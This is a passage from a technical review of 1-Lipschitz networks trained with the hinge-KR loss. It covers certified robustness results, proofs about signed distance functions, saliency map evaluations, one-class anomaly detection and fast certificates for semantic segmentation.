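| Hu and colleagues | EMMA | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

The system trained with EMMA scores 12 points higher at 36/255 than the one trained with the hinge loss, but the layers, depth, width and training schedule also changed, so the loss may not account for the whole gap. Comparisons that change one thing at a time give a better idea of how much each contributes on CIFAR-10.

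| Change | Network | Effect at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate reward added to cross-entropy | LipConvNet, mean of eight depths | +0.7 |
| Logit annealing in place of cross-entropy | LipConvNet, ten layers | +1.3 |
| Worst to best of seven layer types | LiResNet design, with generated images | 1.9 |
| Width doubled | LipNeXt, 64 to 256 million parameters | +2.0 |
| Generated images added | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | +6.0 |

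Lai and colleagues' test of layer types also shows that a leaderboard can mislead. A LiResNet with Cayley layers, trained with the logit annealing loss and generated images, certified 77.7% at 36/255, 16 points more than the original Cayley network. Both networks use the same layer type, so the gap reflects the combined effect of the newer design, the data and the loss, which the comparison doesn't separate.

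The leading systems also do not show which of the newer losses is better. LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, trained with EMMA, certifies 71.2% at 36/255, and BRONet-L with 68 million parameters, trained with annealing, certifies 70.6%. The two networks mix spatial information differently and train their orthogonal matrices differently, and either difference could account for the 0.6-point gap.

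## What has been measured on networks trained with these losses

In theory, if the score f(x) is the signed distance to the decision boundary, the nearest adversarial example to x is x − f(x)∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. A longer step in the same direction reaches the point in the other class that the transport plan matches with x. Networks trained with the hinge-KR loss fit these predictions well on two-dimensional data. Published tests on images mostly examine how the gradients and perturbations look, and include few direct measurements of distance.

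### When a certificate is exact

The signed distance function S(x) of a two-class classifier on a convex region is the distance from x to the decision boundary B if the prediction is positive, and minus that distance if the prediction is negative.

S is 1-Lipschitz. If x and z lie on the same side, let b be the boundary point nearest to z. The distance from x to B is at most ‖x − b‖, which is at most ‖x − z‖ plus the distance from z to B. Swapping x and z gives the reverse inequality, so |S(x) − S(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖. If x and z lie on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses B at some point w. Then |S(x)| ≤ ‖x − w‖ and |S(z)| ≤ ‖w − z‖, and the two lengths add up to ‖x − z‖, so |S(x) − S(z)| = |S(x)| + |S(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖.

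*The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a similar proof, but states the result for any path-connected region. The proof only works if the straight segment between two points stays inside the region. In a C-shaped region, two points facing each other across a gap of width g can have signed distances of g and −g, which differ by 2g.

Because S is 1-Lipschitz, its certificate at x is |S(x)|, which is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. Suppose S(x) > 0, and let b be the boundary point nearest to x. S falls from S(x) to 0 along the segment from x to b, which has length S(x), so its slope along the segment is 1. Where the gradient exists, it is therefore the unit vector pointing from b to x, and b = x − S(x)∇S(x). The same formula holds when S(x) < 0.

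For any 1-Lipschitz f, it takes little compute to test whether the certificate |f(x)| equals the true distance from x to the boundary. The test evaluates f at x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x). The step from x to x′ has length at most |f(x)|, and the boundary cannot be closer than |f(x)|, so the certificate is exact if f(x′) = 0. Otherwise, the true distance is larger than the certificate.

A gradient of length 1 almost everywhere does not guarantee that the score equals the distance to the boundary. Let f(x) = x up to x = 1, then let f fall at slope −1 to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and rise at slope 1 from there. The slope has size 1 everywhere except at the two corners. At x = 2 the score is 1, but the boundary, at x = 0, is 2 away. The test step moves a distance of 1 down the slope to x = 1, where the score is still 1.

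Reaching the partner z in the other class takes a longer step than reaching the boundary. If f falls at slope 1 from x to z and both are correctly classified, the step to z has length |f(x)| + |f(z)|, which is twice the step to the boundary only when the two scores have equal size. In the six-point example with a large hinge weight, the point at 0 has score 2.5 and its partner at 3 has score −0.5, so the step to the partner is 1.2 times the step to the boundary. A doubled step would land at 5, past the partner and close to the positive point at 4.

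### How close trained networks come

In their 2022 paper, Serrurier and colleagues trained a dense network f with the hinge-KR loss to separate two classes, concentric Koch snowflakes in the plane. They then moved randomly sampled points x from both classes to x − f(x)∇f(x). In their plots, the moved points lie on the decision boundary.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compared hinge-KR networks with ordinary networks trained with cross-entropy on five two-dimensional datasets. The hinge-KR scores approximately equalled the signed distance, while the ordinary networks soon gave scores above 1,000 in magnitude. After 10,000 training steps, the ordinary networks' steepest gradient at a training point ranged from 27 to 1,421 across the datasets.

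The 2021 and 2022 papers by Serrurier and colleagues do not report gradient lengths on images, or the ratio of certified radii to the distances that attacks find. There is reason to expect gradients shorter than 1 in their convolutional networks, because they divide each 3 × 3 convolution in their CIFAR-10 network by about 2.94, which is too large a factor for many kernels. For example, a kernel that only copies its centre pixel has Lipschitz constant 1 before the division and 0.34 after it.

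The images in the 2022 paper are consistent with short gradients. Serrurier and colleagues used 10 times the step f(x)∇f(x) to turn a closed mouth into an open one, and 5, 10 and 20 times for moustaches. If f were an exact signed distance, a multiple of 1 would reach the boundary. But they do not give the network's score after each step, so they may have chosen large multiples to make the change easier to see.

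Serrurier and colleagues offer another kind of evidence from their eyeglasses experiment on CelebA. They observe that their hinge-KR network has similar accuracy under different attacks, which would follow if every attack moved along the gradient. At distance 2, its accuracies under the three attacks differ by at most 1.3 points, compared with 5.2 for cross-entropy and 7.9 for the hinge loss. At distance 5, however, they differ by up to 13.4 points, compared with 8.2 for the hinge loss.

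Attacks can agree perfectly even when the certificates are not exact. For f(x) = 0.5x, every sensible attack finds the same nearest adversarial example, at twice the certified radius. Agreement between attacks supports the prediction about direction, but testing the prediction about distance requires the ratio of the adversarial distance to the certified radius.

The ratio can also reveal errors, because a certified radius larger than the distance to a known adversarial example must be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project by Tobler and others that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a certified training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

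### Adversarial images of faces

In their 2021 paper, Serrurier and colleagues used the DeepFool attack to push each CelebA face just past each network's decision boundary. The change is barely visible for the adversarially trained network. For the 1-Lipschitz networks trained with cross-entropy or the hinge loss, it is visible but hard to interpret. With the hinge-KR loss, the attack adds marks around the eyes and the top of the nose on faces without glasses, and tends to erase the glasses on faces that have them. Replacing x with x − 2f(x)∇f(x) produces similar changes without an attack.

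This comparison uses the same layers with all three losses, so it is the most direct evidence that the hinge-KR loss itself makes perturbations readable. But it consists of a few example images judged by eye. It also takes larger perturbations to fool the hinge-KR network, and larger perturbations are easier to see, so size may account for part of the difference.

### Measuring saliency maps

A saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Maps of ordinary networks usually look noisy. The 2022 paper tests whether hinge-KR networks give better maps on Fashion-MNIST, 22 face attributes from CelebA, photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. The ordinary networks in the comparison had the same numbers of layers and units but used ReLU, batch normalisation and cross-entropy.

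On Fashion-MNIST, the hinge-KR network reached 88.6% accuracy and the ordinary network 88.5%. The hinge-KR network used the softmax-weighted form of the loss; the one-against-all form reached only 72.2% at the same margin. On cats and dogs, hinge-KR networks scored 96%, compared with 98% for ordinary networks. On ImageNet, they scored 67%, compared with 75%.

Serrurier and colleagues used two main measures, fidelity and instability. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance the map gives each random group of pixels and the fall in the network's score when that group is replaced with a baseline. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs, so lower is better. The table gives both for plain saliency maps, with random noise as the baseline for fidelity.

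| Dataset | Fidelity, hinge-KR | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, hinge-KR | Instability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The hinge-KR maps are better on every dataset, though the gain in fidelity on cats and dogs is small. The two networks in the CelebA row make quite different decisions. The hinge-KR network finds 86% of moustaches but also reports one on 24% of faces without any. Only 4% of the faces have a moustache, so about one in eight of its positive answers is right. The ordinary network finds 47% of moustaches and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

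Other measures give mixed results. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the score falls, while insertion adds them to a blank image. Serrurier and colleagues say that saliency maps usually rank higher among six explanation methods for hinge-KR networks, but in their four comparisons with a zero baseline, the rank is higher in two, equal in one and lower in one. The compressed size of the maps, a proxy for their complexity, fell from 16.8 to 9.5 kilobytes on CelebA but hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST.

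The ClickMe dataset records which parts of ImageNet photographs people consider important for recognising the object. The score below is the rank correlation between a network's map of the important parts and the human map, divided by the typical agreement between people.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge-KR ResNet-50, 50 million parameters | 70.0 | 0.57 |
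| Hinge-KR ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 71.3 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| Swin transformer | 85.2 | 0.03 |

The hinge-KR networks had the highest agreement in a comparison with more than 100 other networks, including one trained on human maps. Adversarial training did not increase the agreement of a ResNet-50, so robustness alone does not seem to explain the result.

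It is unclear how much the loss contributed to this result, because the paper has no 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy or the hinge loss alone, and such a network might score just as well. The ImageNet network also had a very small margin parameter, m = 0.05. If its pixel values spanned about 255 units, as the description of the preprocessing suggests, this margin corresponds to a radius about 700 times smaller than 36/255. The paper reports no certified accuracy for this network, so its agreement with people is not evidence about networks with large certificates.

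### Readable maps and faithful explanations

A map that highlights what a person would look at may still misrepresent how the network decides, a risk of confirmation bias that Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge. This limits what the ClickMe result can establish, because the score measures a map's similarity to human judgement, not the network's accuracy or the reasons for its decisions.

For an exact signed distance function, the gradient gives the direction of the smallest change that would flip the decision, but it need not show which pixels produced the current score. For example, f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ has a score of 3 at the input (5, 0), and all of it comes from the first coordinate. The saliency map still gives the second coordinate more weight. This matches the move to the nearest boundary point, (3.2, −2.4), which changes the second coordinate by 2.4 and the first by only 1.8.

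BlockMNIST tests faithfulness more directly because each image contains a digit in one block and a meaningless pattern in another, which a faithful map should ignore. For an ordinary network, 43.8% of the top 2.5% of pixels fell in the meaningless block, close to the 50% expected by chance. The share was under 1% for both a hinge-KR network and an adversarially trained one. Among the top 30% of pixels, it was 32.9% for hinge-KR and 29.9% for adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore did better on that measure, although Serrurier and colleagues, who report these figures, say that the hinge-KR maps are better.

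Fidelity scores are higher when the gradient still describes the network's output after a large change to the image. Training for wide margins favours outputs that change steadily over long distances, which would raise fidelity whether or not the network relies on sensible features.

The transport explanation is weakest on ImageNet, where agreement with people is strongest. Following the gradient there did not produce convincing images of another class, and Serrurier and colleagues suggest that transport between a thousand classes may be too hard to define. The high ClickMe score must therefore have another cause, at least in part. Even with two classes, the transport plan matches inputs to minimise the average distance in pixel space. It may match a face without glasses to a different person with glasses, and the path between them then changes everything else that differs as well as adding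 the glasses.

### One-class classification

One-class classification learns to recognise normal data without examples of anomalies. Béthune and colleagues use the signed distance to the edge of the normal data as a score, so an input far outside gets a very negative value. They train a 1-Lipschitz network with the per-example hinge-KR loss against artificial negatives:

1. Draw points uniformly from a box around the data.
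2. Move each point towards the level where f = −m, using the gradient to estimate how far away that level is. A random factor leaves the points spread along the way.
3. Train the network for a few updates on the normal data and these points, then repeat.

Their theorem is that the loss recovers the signed distance, up to a shift of m, if the negatives fill the space outside the data with a gap of 2m. They state it for any positive hinge weight, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the normal data are uniform on [−1, 1], the gap is negligible, and the negatives fill [−3, −1] and [1, 3] with 90% of them on the left. The signed distance peaks at 0. With α as the hinge weight in the class-mean form, the minimiser of the loss peaks at 0.8/(1 + α/11), which is 0.28 for α = 20 and 0.04 for α = 200. The theorem holds in the limit of a large hinge weight, or when the negatives balance the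 normal data on each side.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint also certifies the ranking of inputs. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random anomaly. An attacker with budget ε can lower the normal input's score by at most ε and raise the anomaly's by at most ε, so the certified AUROC counts only pairs in which the normal input scores higher by more than 2ε. If two normal inputs score 0.5 and 0.3 and two anomalies score 0.1 and −0.2, all four pairs are in the right order. Three of them are certain to stay in order at ε = 36/255, so the certified AUROC is 75%. The published formula shifts the scores in the wrong direction, which would make the AUROC rise with ε, but the reported results correctly fall.

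| Dataset | Clean | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 | Deep SVDD, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5 | 89.9 | 78.4 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 22.5 | 64.8 |

On MNIST, the hinge-KR method matches Deep SVDD, an earlier neural method that gives no certificates, and adds a useful guarantee at small radii. On CIFAR-10, it does little better than the 50% of random guessing even without an attack. Training on cats and testing on dogs gave barely 55%. Béthune and colleagues attribute the failure to Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things, so a more exact signed distance would not fix it.

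On tables of numerical data, the method had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods. Isolation forests had the best average rank, 4.5. The method's rank may overstate its performance, because four values of m were tried on each dataset and the best average was reported.

The hinge-KR loss is better suited to learning distances in three dimensions. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) applies it to the surfaces of 3D objects, using a network with 330,000 parameters, a margin m = 0.01 in a box of side 1, and a hinge weight of 100. Competing methods fit precomputed distances and add a penalty that pushes the gradient's length towards 1. A 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the surface cannot overestimate the distance to it, so a rendering program can move along a ray by the score's value without passing through the object. The program needs fewer steps when the slope is closer to 1.

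### Unit-gradient classifiers and segmentation

In 2023, Fabio Brau and others built the unit gradient into the network, aiming to make its score equal the distance to the boundary. In their 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues list this work among those that use the hinge loss, but give no accuracy figures for it. If the architecture already fixes the length of the gradient, the loss only has to place the boundary, so such networks do not need the KR term to get a steep slope. The zigzag function above shows what can still go wrong far from the boundary.

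Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, bound how many pixels' predicted classes an attack can change. Each pixel has its own certified radius, calculated from the gap between its top two scores. When the network is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of L2 norm at most ε changes the outputs of different pixels by amounts whose squares add up to at most ε². To compute the bound, they sort the pixels from smallest radius to largest and count how many squared radii they can add before the total passes ε².

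Suppose four correctly classified pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and ε = 0.36. The squared radii are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25, and ε² is about 0.13. The two smallest squared radii add up to 0.05, which is below ε², but the three smallest add up to 0.14, which is above it. An attack can therefore change at most two pixels, and certified pixel accuracy is 50%. Treating each pixel separately would certify only the last one, or 25%. The bound is still pessimistic, since there may be no input perturbation that produces the output change it allows.

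Massena and colleagues certify a 1024 × 1024 street scene from the Cityscapes dataset in under 0.1 seconds. An earlier smoothing method took 1,204 seconds per image. In their tests, Massena and colleagues' method was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, with comparable certificates. Their bound needs only the Lipschitz constant and the score gaps, so it holds whatever loss was used in training. The speed is an advantage of 1-Lipschitz networks in general, but the loss affects the size of the gaps.
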